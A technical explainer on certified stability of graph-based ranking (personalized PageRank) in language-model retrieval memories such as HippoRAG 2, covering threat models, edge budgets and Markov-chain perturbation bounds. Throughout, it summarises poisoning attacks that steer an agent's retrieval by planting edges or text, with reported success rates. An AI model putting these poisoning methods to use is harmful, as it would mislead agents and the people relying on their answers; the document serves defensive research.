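# Certified stability of graph-based ranking in AI retrieval under adversarial edge changes

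## Random-walk retrieval and what a certificate promises

A stability certificate for graph-based ranking is a mathematical proof that a limited set of changes to a graph cannot alter a stated result of ranking its nodes. This matters for AI retrieval because several recent language-model agents keep their long-term memory in a graph and choose what to read by ranking its nodes. Anyone who can add or remove connections in such a graph may be able to steer the agent toward some stored texts and away from others without writing any text the agent reads, and a certificate puts a provable limit on that influence.

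In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches a store of text for passages relevant to a question and adds them to the language model's prompt. The simplest version turns the question and each passage into vectors, called embeddings, and picks the passages whose vectors are closest to the question's. This method scores each passage separately, so it works badly when the answer is spread over several passages. For example, to name the county where a footballer was born, the model needs one passage that gives the birthplace and another that gives the county, and the second may not mention the footballer.

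A graph memory joins passages, entities and facts by weighted edges, so a search can move from the footballer to the town and from the town to the county. The usual way to rank its nodes is personalized PageRank, a variant of the algorithm Google developed for web search. A random walker moves along the edges and repeatedly jumps back to nodes that match the query. A node's score is its long-run share of the walker's visits. For a single starting node, *Equivalence of Personalized PageRank and Successor Representations* (2025) describes this score as the long-run probability of finding the walker at the scored node "with regular restarts".

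### From question to prompt in HippoRAG 2

*From RAG to Memory* (Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues, 2025) describes HippoRAG 2, a graph memory that builds its graph before any question arrives. A language model reads each passage and extracts triples such as ("Erik Hort", "born in", "Montebello"). Each subject or object becomes a phrase node, and each triple becomes an edge between its subject and object. Each passage also gets a node, with an edge to every phrase the model extracted from it. An embedding model then adds a synonym edge between any two phrases whose similarity exceeds 0.8.

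For the 11,656 passages that the team collected from MuSiQue, a benchmark of multi-step questions, the graph has 96,944 nodes and about 1.4 million edges, of which about 80% are synonym edges. These edges exist because two vectors are close together, not because a passage states the connection.

The system compares the question's embedding with those of the triples, keeps the five closest triples and uses a language model to remove the irrelevant ones. If no triple survives, the system skips the walk and falls back on plain embedding search, so the edges don't affect the ranking for that question. This happened in 18 of 100 imperfect retrievals that the team examined. If any triples survive, up to five phrases from them become seeds, the nodes at which the walker can restart. Every passage also becomes a seed, weighted by its similarity to the question times 0.05. After the walk, the system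 ranks the passages by their scores and passes the top k to the model that writes the answer.

The team's example is the question about the footballer Erik Hort. The phrase seeds are "Montebello" with weight 1.0, "Erik Hort" with 0.995 and "New York" with 0.989, while the best-matching passage starts with only 0.05. Plain embedding search ranks the passage on Hort first, followed by passages on a park in Minnesota and the English county of Hertfordshire. The walk raises the passage on Montebello, which names the county the question asks for, to third place.

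The prompt contains the question and the text of the chosen passages, but not the graph's edges. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) build their analysis on this difference in *Selection Integrity for LLM Graph Memory*. A planted passage has to enter the prompt to mislead the model, and a filter can inspect it there. A planted edge acts earlier, by changing the route of the walk and therefore which genuine passages rank highest. A defence that checks the origin of every retrieved passage will correctly find them all authentic and still miss the attack. Fei and colleagues measured wrong answers that HippoRAG 2 produced in this way.

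### The equation behind the scores

The walk uses a transition matrix S, whose entry S(i, j) is the probability that a walker at node i who follows an edge goes to node j. In a weighted graph, this is the weight of the edge between i and j divided by the total weight of all edges at i, so every row of S sums to 1. *Mathematical Properties and Analysis of Google's PageRank*, by Ipsen and Wills, gives the version for web pages, where a page with no outgoing links needs a substitute row.

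At each step the walker follows an edge with probability c, the damping factor. With probability 1 − c it restarts instead, at a node drawn from the restart vector v, whose entries sum to 1. The scores form the stationary distribution π, and they satisfy

π = (1 − c)v + cπS

with π and v as row vectors. For a single node i, the score π(i) is (1 − c)v(i), which comes directly from restarts, plus c times whatever its neighbours pass on. Because c is less than 1, the equation has exactly one solution. Ipsen and Wills rewrite it as the linear system π(I − cS) = (1 − c)v, where I is the identity matrix, and this is the form to use for solving it. Bertram and Jensen (2026), in *Personalized PageRank Estimation in Undirected Graphs*, define the same scores by a walk that starts at a seed and stops with a fixed probability at each step; the score of a node is then the probability that the walk ends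 there.

The scores always sum to 1, so an attacker who edits edges can only move score from some nodes to others. The attacker also cannot push the score π(i) below (1 − c)v(i), called the restart floor, because the remaining term, cπS, is never negative. With five equally weighted seeds and c = 0.5, each seed has a floor of 0.1. A node at which the walker never restarts has a floor of zero, so its whole score depends on edges.

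The floor holds only while v stays fixed. In HippoRAG 2, a new triple could break this condition by changing the seeds, because the system matches the question against the same triples that supply the edges.

How much the floor protects a passage in HippoRAG 2 depends on which description of the system one follows. In the team's paper, every passage is a seed, but with little weight. In the footballer example, the three phrases have a combined weight of nearly 3 and the best passage has 0.05. After scaling to a sum of 1, that passage's entry in v is at most 0.0162, so its floor is at most 0.0081, and the thousands of other passages reduce it further. Fei and colleagues, who ran one version of the code, describe restarts only at entities found in the question, with the language-model filter applied after the walk. Under that description, a passage outside the seeds has no floor. This resembles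 the system's first version, described in *HippoRAG* (Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues, 2024), which extracted named entities from the question and restarted only at the nodes matching them. A certificate for a deployed memory therefore has to take v from the running system, because the published description may not match it.

The accounts agree that HippoRAG 2's damping factor, c, is 0.5, which the team chose by tuning on 100 MuSiQue training questions. This is well below the usual value of 0.85, Google's original setting. HippoRAG 2 uses the igraph graph library, whose R manual page, *The Page Rank algorithm*, also gives 0.85 as the default. The walker follows an average of c/(1 − c) edges between restarts, which is 1 at c = 0.5 and about 5.7 at c = 0.85, so HippoRAG 2's setting keeps the walker close to the seeds.

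The same letter can mean the damping factor, c, in one source and the restart probability, 1 − c, in another. Ipsen and Wills write α for c, as does *GAAMA* (2026), an agent memory with damping 0.6, but Bertram and Jensen write α for 1 − c. Fei and colleagues use α for the damping factor in their main text and for the restart probability in an appendix. The letter d is the damping factor in igraph's *page_rank.Rd* but the restart probability in *Where to Look and What to Use* (2026), which describes a memory for long conversations. The 2024 HippoRAG paper calls its 0.5 a damping factor but defines it as the restart probability. The confusion is harmless at 0.5, where c and 1 − c are equal. But someone who read a damping factor of 0.85 as a restart probability would compute with a walker that follows an average of 0.18 edges between restarts instead of 5.7, and would certify stability that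 the real system lacks.

### Four nodes, solved by hand

Consider an example graph with four nodes and three undirected edges: S–A with weight 3, S–B with weight 1 and B–C with weight 1. Node S, which is unrelated to the transition matrix S, is the only seed, and c is 0.5. A, B and C are the stored items ranked for a place in the prompt.

The edges at node S weigh 4 in total, so a walker leaving it goes to A with probability 3/4 and to B with probability 1/4. From A the only way is back to S. From B the walker goes to S or C with equal probability, and from C it can only return to B. The equation for π becomes four small ones:

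- π(A) = ½ · ¾ · π(S) = ⅜ π(S)
- π(C) = ½ · ½ · π(B) = ¼ π(B)
- π(B) = ½ (¼ π(S) + π(C))
- π(S) = ½ + ½ (π(A) + ½ π(B))

Putting π(C) into the equation for π(B) gives π(B) = π(S)/7, and so π(C) = π(S)/28. The last equation becomes π(S) = ½ + (25/112) π(S), which gives π(S) = 56/87. The other scores are 21/87 for A, 8/87 for B and 2/87 for C.

In decimals, A has 0.241, B has 0.092 and C has 0.023. A leads B by 0.149, and B leads C by 0.069. If the agent reads two items, it reads A and B. Node S has a floor of 0.5, and the three items have no floor.

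Now suppose someone adds an edge S–C with weight 2 without changing the text of A, B or C. The edges at S now have a total weight of 6, so the walker's chance of going from S to A falls from 3/4 to 1/2, and its chance of going to C rises from 0 to 1/3. Solving again gives A 69/431, C 54/431 and B 32/431. The agent now reads A and C, and B has dropped out of the prompt although neither its text nor its edges changed.

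### Certificate, soundness, completeness

A certificate is defined for a clean graph, a query, a threat model (the set of changes an attacker may make), and an output that should stay the same. It is a proof that no change in the set alters that output. A failed search for attacks is weaker evidence, because the search may have missed an attack that works.

In the four-node graph a complete analysis fits in a few lines. Suppose the attacker may add the edge S–C with any weight w up to a limit W, a very simple edge budget, and the output to protect is the pair {A, B}. Write u for π(S)/(4 + w). Solving the equations with w left open gives

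- π(A) = 3u/2
- π(B) = 2u(3w + 2)/(8w + 7)
- π(C) = u(4w² + 5w + 1)/(8w + 7)

The difference π(C) − π(B) equals u(w − 1)(4w + 3)/(8w + 7), which is negative when w is below 1, so the pair {A, B} is safe for every limit W below 1. If W is 1, the attacker can make C tie with B, and if W is above 1, the attacker can rank C above B.

A certification method is sound if it never certifies a case that an attacker can break, and complete if it certifies every case that an attacker cannot break. A method that certified {A, B} only for limits up to 0.5 would be sound but incomplete, because the selection is also safe at W = 0.8. A method that certified it at W = 1.5 would be unsound. Unsoundness is the worse failure because it produces false guarantees, whereas incompleteness makes a method less useful by leaving some safe queries undecided. A method that never certifies anything is trivially sound,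 so the usefulness of a sound method depends on how many real queries it certifies and under what budget.

The exact answer was easy to compute here because only one edge could change. In the MuSiQue graph, an edge could run between any of about 4.7 billion pairs of nodes, and an attacker may change several edges at once, so trying every combination is infeasible.

### Four promises that sound alike

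"Stable retrieval" can mean that the scores change little, that one item stays ranked above another, that the top-k set stays the same, or that the agent gives the same answer. Proving one of these does not necessarily prove the others.

Small score movement is the easiest to prove. Ipsen and Wills, for example, bound the total movement, the sum of the absolute changes in all the scores. The trouble is that the total does not reveal where the score went. Compare the new S–C edge with a different edit, which raises the weight of S–A from 3 to 30:

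| Graph | Node S | A | B | C | Total movement | Top two items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.644 | 0.241 | 0.092 | 0.023 | – | A, B |
| S–C added, weight 2 | 0.640 | 0.160 | 0.074 | 0.125 | 0.205 | A, C |
| S–A raised to 30 | 0.664 | 0.321 | 0.012 | 0.003 | 0.199 | A, B |

The two edits move almost the same total amount of score, but one replaces an item in the prompt and the other leaves the whole order intact. We can therefore draw conclusions about retrieval from a bound on score movement only after comparing it with the margins between item scores.

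A guarantee that one item stays ahead of another covers only the order of that pair. In the four-node graph, A stays ahead of B however heavy the new S–C edge is, because the formulas give π(A) = 1.5u and π(B) < 0.75u. This guarantee needs no limit on W, but it doesn't cover B's lead over C, which B loses once the weight passes 1. A stays ahead of C until the weight reaches about 2.65.

The top-k set stays the same only if every selected item stays ahead of every item left out. With k = 2 in the small graph, A and B must both stay ahead of C, so the set is only as stable as the weaker of these two leads. With k = 5 and the 11,656 MuSiQue passages, a single question involves 58,255 such leads. Order within the set does not matter. If B overtook A and both stayed ahead of C, the selection would be unchanged.

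The certificate must also apply to the set that the system actually returns, so it must cover the score used for the final sort, which is not always π. *AtomMem* (2026) scores individual facts by the stationary distribution, with the restart vector computed from the retrieval scores of its seed facts. *Where to Look and What to Use* ranks whole conversation sessions by adding up the scores of six kinds of memory unit, so changes that cancel out within a session do not affect the ranking. *GAAMA* divides the walk's scores by the largest one among the candidates and adds them, at a low weight, to similarity scores. An item's final score can therefore fall because another item's walk score rose, even if its own walk score did not change.

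Users care about the agent's answer, which is what a certificate on the graph applies to least directly. The answer stays the same if the same passages arrive with the same text in the same order and the model always gives the same response to the same prompt. Each of those conditions can fail. Fei and colleagues ran their model at temperature 0, which is meant to remove randomness, and still saw error rates vary by about 0.02 between runs.

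The order of the selected passages can matter too. In one of their attacks on a MuSiQue question, the agent switched to a wrong answer. The main text reports that the correct passage fell out of the top k, but the detailed trace shows it dropping only from first place to second. If the trace is right, a guarantee that this passage stays in the selection would have held even though the answer was wrong. An agent may also lose a passage it did not need and answer as before, so preserving the answer does not always require an unchanged set.

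None of the four promises covers the quality of the clean result. On MuSiQue, HippoRAG 2 ranks 74.7% of the passages needed for an answer in its top five. When a needed passage is missing, a certificate for the top five proves only that the attacker cannot change that incomplete selection.

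## Choosing which edge changes to guard against

A certificate covers only the changes in its threat model, so its author has to decide what an attacker can do before proving anything. A guarantee against more kinds of change is more useful, but fewer retrievals will qualify for it. In the four-node graph, the selection {A, B} was safe below weight 1 only because the attacker could change no edge except S–C.

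### Fixed and fragile edges

*Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations* (Bojchevski and Günnemann, 2019) presents certificates for programs that classify the nodes of a graph, but its way of specifying a threat model also suits retrieval. It divides the possible edges into fixed edges, which the attacker cannot change, and fragile edges, which the attacker can switch on or off. If the attacker can only add edges, all edges in the clean graph are fixed and some absent ones are fragile. If the attacker can only delete edges, the existing edges are fragile and absent ones stay absent. Because each fragile edge can be on or off, twenty of them allow more than a million different graphs.

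In a memory, permissions should decide which edges are fixed, and importance is a poor substitute. *Adversarial Edge Perturbation Framework in Graph-based Retrieval* describes a model trained to choose between one and five edges whose deletion pushes a given node down a ranking. On Cora, a network of scientific papers, the model demoted 60% of its targets, while choosing edges by the degree or PageRank of their endpoints demoted only 38%. That ranking came from learned vectors, not a random walk, so the percentages don't carry over to random-walk rankings. But they suggest that protecting only the edges at prominent nodes leaves damaging ones open to attack.

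Mathematical convenience is also a poor reason to treat an edge as fixed. In their experiments, Bojchevski and Günnemann fixed a spanning tree, a minimal set of edges that connects all the nodes, so that every node stayed reachable, though they note that their method doesn't require this. The four-node graph is a tree, so under the same rule an attacker could not delete any of its edges. In a real store without this protection, deleting S–B would leave both B and C with a score of zero.

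### Additions, deletions or both

Bojchevski and Günnemann certified considerably more nodes when the attacker could only delete edges than when the attacker could also add them. One reason is that there are far more edges to add than to delete. Their version of Cora has 8,416 edges but nearly 9 million ordered pairs of nodes that an edge could connect.

For a memory, additions are usually the more realistic threat. *RAG Safety* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied question answering over public knowledge graphs, where deleting a fact often takes more permissions than adding one. The attacker could insert at most 20 triples per question, using only entities and relations already in the graph. This was less than 0.5% of the part of the graph relevant to a question, which held about 4,200 triples on average. On the WebQSP benchmark, the attack lowered the RoG system's F1 score, which combines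 the precision and completeness of its answers, from 70.3% to 38.1%. Inserting 20 random triples lowered it only to 67.4%.

An attacker who can only add edges can still demote a node, because a walker's chances of taking each edge at a node must sum to 1, so a new edge lowers the chances of the others. In the four-node graph, the added S–C edge drew walkers away from A, just as removing part of the S–A edge would. An ordinary write can also act as a deletion. In Graphiti, a graph memory for agents, one contradicting statement can make the system mark another person's fact as expired. Fei and colleagues found that an agent searching only unexpired facts then got 64% of its previously correct answers wrong.

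### Budgets for a node and for the whole graph

An attacker who can change every fragile edge at once is usually too strong to certify anything against, so threat models add a budget. Let E be the clean graph's edges, Ẽ the edges after the attack, and Eᵛ and Ẽᵛ the edges in each that leave node v. Bojchevski and Günnemann admit every graph on the same nodes that meets three conditions:

- Ẽ consists of all the fixed edges plus some subset of the fragile ones.
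- |Ẽ \ E| + |E \ Ẽ| ≤ B
- |Ẽᵛ \ Eᵛ| + |Eᵛ \ Ẽᵛ| ≤ b_v for every node v

Here, |Ẽ \ E| is the number of added edges and |E \ Ẽ| is the number of deleted edges. B is therefore a global budget for the whole graph, and b_v is a local budget for node v.

Local and global budgets restrict different attackers. In the MuSiQue graph, a local budget of one edge per node would allow 96,944 changes at once, spread across the graph. A global budget of six allows only six changes, but all of them could be at one seed.

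The choice also determines what a computer can prove. With local budgets alone, Bojchevski and Günnemann use policy iteration to find the exact worst case efficiently. The worst edges for a given comparison are then the same for every restart vector, which helps in a memory, where each question has its own restart vector. Adding a global budget makes the problem NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves all large cases efficiently. For this case, they compute a lower bound on the margin, which gives a sound but incomplete certificate.

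Their edges are directed, whereas those in a graph memory usually run both ways, so adding S–C changes where walkers go from both S and C. The directed method can still be applied by treating S–C as two directed edges that change independently. This only gives the attacker extra options, such as opening the route from S to C but not the way back, so the certificate stays sound but misses some safe cases. The global budget also has to double, because six undirected edges are twelve directed ones. A certificate computed with B = 6 would cover only three undirected edges.

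### Why counting edges is not enough

In this formulation an edge is either present or absent, but a memory's edges have weights. The weight of a new edge can matter more than the number of new edges.

Suppose the edges at a node have a total weight of s and an attacker adds one of weight w. A share w/(s + w) of the walkers that leave the node along an edge now take the new one, and each old edge keeps s/(s + w) of its former traffic.

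| Weight of the new edge | Share diverted when s = 4 | Share diverted when s = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 16 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| 60 | 0.94 | 0.75 |

Each row of the table is a single edge change. If edge weights are unconstrained, an attacker with a budget of one edge can redirect almost all the traffic that leaves a node.

Capping each new edge at weight 1 gives limited protection, because many seeds have little total edge weight. Fei and colleagues describe a question from the HotpotQA benchmark with five seeds. Four seeds each had a total weight of 3, so one new edge of weight 1 diverted a quarter of their walkers. The fifth was a hub with a total weight of 20 and lost only 1/21. Adding one such edge at each seed brought a wrong passage into the top five. Across four HippoRAG 2 graphs, adding six edges of weight 1 or less changed the selection for 32–50%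 of the questions that used the walk. Heavier edges changed the selection for more questions, but the effect levelled off at a weight of about 16.

Limiting the share itself is therefore better. To keep the diverted share at or below τ, the attacker's weight at a node must not exceed τs/(1 − τ). For τ = 0.25, this limit is 1.33 at a node with s = 4 and 6.67 at one with s = 20.

A share cap is a sensible assumption for a certificate, but it doesn't guarantee stable retrieval by itself, since several seeds can each lose a quarter of their walkers. Fei and colleagues tested a 25% cap on each writer's share in a memory of two-person conversations. Against one attack pattern, a correct record stayed in the top five for 58.2% of questions with the cap and 48.4% without it. Against another, it stayed there for 50.7% with the cap and 50.5% without it.

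### When text becomes edges

Many attackers cannot write edges directly. HippoRAG 2, for example, accepts only text. In such systems, a limit on documents or words does not tightly limit the number of edge changes. The MuSiQue graph has roughly 120 edges per passage, so one ordinary passage can far exceed a budget of six edges.

Editing existing text can do the same. *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested Microsoft's GraphRAG, which extracts a graph and summarises groups of related entities, and LightRAG, a lighter alternative. The researchers changed 60 of the 134,072 words in a Wikipedia article, mainly making it less clear which mentions referred to the same entity. After such edits, accuracy fell from 95% to 50% in GraphRAG and from 90% to 45% in LightRAG. The tests were small, with 20 to 30 questions per document.

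The damage to the graph is the more useful result here. GraphRAG extracted 379 edges from the clean article and 390 from the edited one, but only 27.7% of the original edges survived, which means about 274 deletions and 285 additions. As the admissible set counts changes, the 60-word edit required a budget of 559, although the number of edges rose by only 11. Some of these changes may be noise, since the comparison uses one clean graph and one edited graph, and a language model can extract different edges from the same text on different runs.

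*GraphRAG under Fire* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who can only add text and cannot see the graph. An older attack, designed for retrieval without a graph, succeeded on 88.4% of MuSiQue questions in that setting but on only 57.6% against GraphRAG, so extraction gives some protection against text written without a graph in mind. The paper's own attack targeted relations that several questions share. It raised the success rate against GraphRAG to 89.2% on MuSiQue and reached up to 98% in other tests. Each poisoned relation affected 2.3 to 3.4 questions on average, so a budget set separately for each question would count the same change several times.

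They also labelled every passage with a trust score, which cut the attack success rate on MuSiQue from 89.2% to 45.7%. However, the poisoned passages had the lower score from the start, so the result shows that knowing which sources are doubtful helps, but not how to identify them.

Of these text-poisoning studies, *KEPo* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the closest to the present subject because it included HippoRAG 2. The planted texts presented a false claim as the latest development of a true one. HippoRAG 2 gave the attacker's chosen answer to 72.6% of questions about stories, 39.9% of medical questions and 72.5% of MuSiQue questions. In a test on GraphRAG, lengthening the planted text beyond 100 to 120 words did little to make the attack more successful, so a limit on document length would not stop it.

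*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) reports lower success rates in an experiment with a preregistered hypothesis. Poisoning through shared relations succeeded on 22 of 150 targets, compared with 33 for ordinary text injection. The researchers had predicted the opposite order, though the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

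Planted text can change which genuine passages the system retrieves, and it can also have an effect inside the prompt. All these success rates combine the two effects, but a certificate for the ranking of genuine passages addresses only the first. Fei and colleagues measured the first effect separately by adding short passages about a question's entities to HippoRAG 2 and counting only the cases in which the top five passages changed but included none of the attacker's. This happened for 36.5% of 200 questions. Similar passages about unrelated entities changed nothing.

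### New nodes and new seeds

The admissible set above keeps the nodes fixed, but a new document usually adds nodes. If nodes are easy to create, an attacker can gain influence in the graph by adding many of them, just as someone in a Sybil attack gains influence by creating many false identities.

*Improved Distortion and Spam Resistance for PageRank* (Farach-Colton, Goldberg and colleagues, 2019) models a web spammer who can create pages and change the links on them for free, and can acquire existing pages outside a trusted set at a cost. The paper shows that no ranking method can resist this spammer if it ignores which pages are trusted. The spammer could build an exact copy of the web. Without trusted pages, nothing distinguishes the copy from the original, so the method may give the copy half or more of the total score.

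If the walker instead restarts only at a trusted page, a spammer who acquires pages with a combined score of x can raise their total score to at most about x/(1 − c), however many new pages they add. This is because a walker who enters the spammer's pages stays for an average of 1/(1 − c) steps before restarting. A score of 0.01 can grow to 0.02 at c = 0.5, or to 0.067 at c = 0.85.

This protection depends on links being one-way. A spammer's page can link to a trusted page, but walkers can't follow that link back to the spammer. In a memory with undirected edges, connecting a new node to a seed immediately diverts some of the seed's walkers to the new node. The threat model should therefore limit the total weight of the edges between new and existing nodes, since walkers can reach the new nodes only through those edges.

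That last statement holds only if the walk never restarts at a new node. In HippoRAG 2's published design, the walk can restart at a planted passage, which becomes a seed like any other. In the footballer example, sixty planted passages that each matched the question as well as the best genuine one would together outweigh the three phrase seeds.

New text can also replace seeds, because a planted triple can push a genuine one out of the five that HippoRAG 2 keeps. With five equally weighted seeds, replacing one removes 0.2 from one entry of v and adds 0.2 to another, a total change of 0.4. At c = 0.5, the displaced node also loses its floor of 0.1. A threat model must either exclude such changes, for instance by assuming that seeds come only from trusted triples, or limit how much v can change.

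### A filled-in threat model for a shared memory

Suppose a planning agent, a note-taking agent and a web-browsing agent share a memory, and the operator worries that a malicious website could take control of the browsing agent. Fei and colleagues study a similar attacker, a single writer that stays within its permissions, can read the graph and knows which entities a question will match. Some memory systems let such a writer add edges directly. Graphiti accepts a fact that links two entities, and LightRAG accepts entities and relationships. The table gives one possible threat model for the shared memory, with illustrative numbers.

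| Choice | Setting | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Protected output | The five highest-ranked passages among those from the other two agents | The certificate uses the final ranking scores |
| Attacker | The browsing agent alone, with full knowledge of the graph and the seeds | Each agent has its own credentials |
| Fixed edges | Every edge that comes from the other agents' writes | The store refuses to edit, delete or expire them |
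| Fragile edges | The browsing agent's existing edges and any edge it could add | Each edge has write provenance |
| Local budget | At any existing node, the browsing agent's edges weigh at most a quarter as much as the fixed ones | The store checks the weights before saving |
| Global budget | A total weight change of 600 since the last reviewed copy of the graph | The store keeps a running total |
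| New nodes | Allowed, with their edges to existing nodes counted in both budgets | The same two checks |
| Seeds | Unaffected by the browsing agent | The system computes v only from the other agents' triples and passages |

The local budget limits the browsing agent's share to 0.2 at every existing node that has fixed edges. The global budget corresponds to about five average passages at MuSiQue's density, if a typical edge weighs about 1. Provenance has to cover synonym edges too, so if the browsing agent's text introduces a phrase, the synonym edges at that phrase count as the browsing agent's, even though the system created them. When a document would exceed a budget, the store holds it for review, which delays useful information as well as attacks.

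A threat model is badly chosen if it includes a setting that nothing enforces. A budget with no time limit is a similar problem, because five edge changes a day add up to 1,825 a year.

A budget can also exempt the most vulnerable nodes. In their experiments, Bojchevski and Günnemann gave each node a local budget equal to its number of edges minus 11, plus an adjustable attack strength, with a minimum of zero. A node with three edges therefore has no budget until the strength reaches 9. This rule is reasonable for comparing classifiers, since well-connected nodes tend to be harder to attack. In a memory, it could exempt small seeds like those in the HotpotQA question, where a single edge of weight 1 diverts a quarter of the walkers.

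Choosing the budget after seeing how many questions it would certify is also a bad sign. A limit of 600 edge changes may leave few questions certified, and a limit of six would look much better in a report. But if the browsing agent can still add five passages before anyone reviews them, the limit of six understates what an attacker could change.

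## Bounding how far the scores can move

This section bounds how far any allowed change can move the scores. A tilde marks a quantity after an attack, so π becomes π̃ and S becomes S̃. The total movement of the scores is ‖π̃ − π‖₁. The tools for bounding it come from perturbation theory for Markov chains, which studies how changes in a random process's transition probabilities affect its long-run behaviour.

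### Condition numbers

A Markov chain is a process whose next state depends only on its current one, and the walk behind personalized PageRank is an example. Its full transition matrix is T = cS + (1 − c)1v, where 1 is a column of ones, so each row combines the edges at a node with the restarts. The scores then satisfy π = πT. Most perturbation results for Markov chains have the form

‖π̃ − π‖ ≤ κ ‖T̃ − T‖∞

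For a matrix, ‖·‖∞ is the largest sum of absolute values in any row, so the right-hand side depends on the node whose transition probabilities change most. The multiplier κ is called a condition number, and anyone who knows the clean chain can compute it before an attack.

*On Optimal Condition Numbers For Markov Chains* (Kirkland, Neumann and Sze, 2008) traces the approach to Schweitzer's 1968 error analysis. In modern notation, that analysis gives the exact identity π̃ − π = π̃(T̃ − T)A#, where A = I − T and A# is the group inverse of A. The group inverse is a substitute for the ordinary inverse, which A lacks because its rows sum to zero. Entry (i, j) of A# is how many more times a walker is expected to visit node j if it starts at node i rather than at a node drawn from π. If these entries are large, the starting node affects the walker's visits for a long time, and so does a step to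 a different node along the way.

Several condition numbers follow from this identity. One uses the fundamental matrix, Z = A# + 1π. Another uses an ergodicity coefficient, η, which is half the largest total absolute difference between two rows of a matrix. For T, η is 0 if every node has the same next-step probabilities and 1 if two nodes have no next step in common. A third uses mean first passage times, the average numbers of steps a walker needs to get from one node to another. The table applies these condition numbers to the four-node graph with c = 0.5.

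| Built from | Condition number | What it limits | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fundamental matrix | Largest absolute row sum of Z | Total movement | 2.02 |
| Group inverse | Largest absolute row sum of A# | Total movement | 2.79 |
| Ergodicity coefficient of T | 1/(1 − η(T)) | Total movement | 2.00 |
| Ergodicity coefficient of A# | η(A#) | Total movement | 1.63 |
| Group inverse | Largest absolute entry of A# | Change in any one score | 1.06 |
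| First passage times | Half the longest average time to reach the most accessible node | Change in any one score | 0.86 |
| First passage times | Half the largest ratio between the time to reach a node from elsewhere and the time to return to it | Change in any one score | 0.59 |

Cho and Meyer compared eight condition numbers in 2001. The table lists seven of them, and the eighth, built from differences within the columns of A#, always equals the one in the last row. Kirkland and colleagues proved that η(A#) is the smallest possible condition number for total movement and that the one in the last row is the smallest possible for a single score, so a different condition number cannot tighten either bound.

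Even the best condition number gives a loose bound. Adding the edge S–C with weight 2 to the four-node graph changes a row of T by at most 0.67, so η(A#) limits the total movement to 1.09, but the actual movement is 0.205. Most of the gap arises because the row that changes most belongs to node C, where the walker spends only 2.3% of its time before the attack. A condition number must also cover the same change at a node the walker visits often.

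### Why slow mixing makes scores fragile

A chain mixes slowly if a walker's starting point still affects its likely position after many steps. In such a chain, the second-largest eigenvalue of the transition matrix is close to 1. *Sensitivity of the Stationary Distribution of a Markov Chain* (Meyer, 1994) calls it well known that small changes in the transition probabilities can then greatly alter some of the long-run shares.

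Suppose a chain has two nodes, and at each step the walker switches nodes with probability 0.001. It spends half its time at each node. If an attacker raises the chance of leaving one node to 0.003, the walker's share of time there falls to 0.25 and its share at the other node rises to 0.75. Changing one switching probability by 0.002 has moved the shares by a total of 0.5. A store with two topics and very few edges between them would behave similarly if its walk had no restarts.

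Long routes have the same effect as rare crossings. *A Critical Account of Perturbation Analysis of Markov Chains* (Abbas, Berkhout and Heidergott, 2016) compares a ring of nodes with a star, in which every outer node connects only to the centre. The smallest condition number for a single score grows in proportion to the size of the ring but does not depend on the size of the star. For a ring of 1,000 nodes on which the walker stays put half the time, this condition number is 250. Since no score can change by more than 1, the bound is useful for this ring only if every row of T changes by less than 0.004.

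Restarts remove this dependence on size and shape. Ipsen and Wills note that T has eigenvalue 1 and that its other eigenvalues are c times the remaining eigenvalues of S, so these other eigenvalues of T cannot exceed c in magnitude. The ergodicity coefficient η(T) is also at most c, because every row of T includes the same restart probabilities, which account for 1 − c of the row's total. The condition number 1/(1 − η(T)) is therefore at most 1/(1 − c), which is 2 at c = 0.5 for a ring of any length.

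In the two-node chain, restarts divided equally between the nodes reduce the total movement from 0.5 to 0.14 at c = 0.99, to 0.011 at c = 0.85 and to 0.002 at c = 0.5.

*Uniform Stability of Markov Chains* (Ipsen and Meyer, 1994) proves that if one long-run share is insensitive relative to its own size, then all of them are insensitive in absolute terms. A walk with a single seed meets this condition because a walker anywhere in the graph returns to the seed in at most 1/(1 − c) steps on average. But absolute stability allows large relative changes in small scores. In one of the paper's three-node examples, a change of about 0.0002 in the transition matrix raises a share from about 0.00000001 to 0.0001, a factor of 10,000. Most passages in a large memory have very small scores, so those scores could also grow many times larger while the total change stayed tiny.

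### Bounds for individual entries, and how loose the general ones are

A single condition number cannot show that some transition probabilities matter far more than others. Thiede, Van Koten and Weare (2014), in *Sharp Entrywise Perturbation Bounds for Markov Chains*, give each one its own sensitivity. Let L be a matrix whose entries are no larger than those of T or T̃, so that it holds the part of the chain that survives every allowed change. Let Q(i, j) be the probability that a walker who leaves node i reaches node j before returning to i, counting only movements allowed by L. Then every node m satisfies

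|ln π̃(m) − ln π(m)| ≤ Σ |T̃(i, j) − T(i, j)| / Q(i, j)

where the sum covers all pairs of different nodes. The bound is sharp in the sense that no valid sensitivity could be less than half of 1/Q(i, j).

Their test case is a particle that moves around a circle with two valleys separated by peaks. The particle rarely crosses a peak, so the chain mixes slowly, and all eight condition numbers that Cho and Meyer compared grow exponentially with the number of positions. Even so, many of the sensitivities to individual transition probabilities stay small. The particle easily reaches either valley from a peak, so changing its transition probabilities there makes little difference. The results are very sensitive to the probability of a direct jump between the valleys, because the particle rarely makes that journey otherwise. The same reasoning suggests that a new edge between two distant parts of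 a memory is more dangerous than one between nodes that the walker already visits one after the other.

However, the bound is weak as a certificate for retrieval. For the new S–C edge, a tighter logarithmic version in the same paper still allows any score to change by a factor of 62. C's score actually rises by a factor of 5.45, and A's falls by about a third. The same limit applies to every node, so the large relative increase at C also loosens the guarantee for A. Computing all the sensitivities also requires inverting a matrix with one row per node. For the MuSiQue graph, this matrix would have 9.4 billion entries and take up about 75 gigabytes.

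Abbas and colleagues prove more generally that a condition-number bound usually doesn't become accurate as the change gets smaller. The bound and the true movement both shrink in proportion to the change, so the ratio between them approaches a fixed value. In the four-node graph, the best condition number overestimates the total movement by a factor of 5.3 when the new S–C edge has weight 2, and by a factor of 9.2 when the edge is extremely light.

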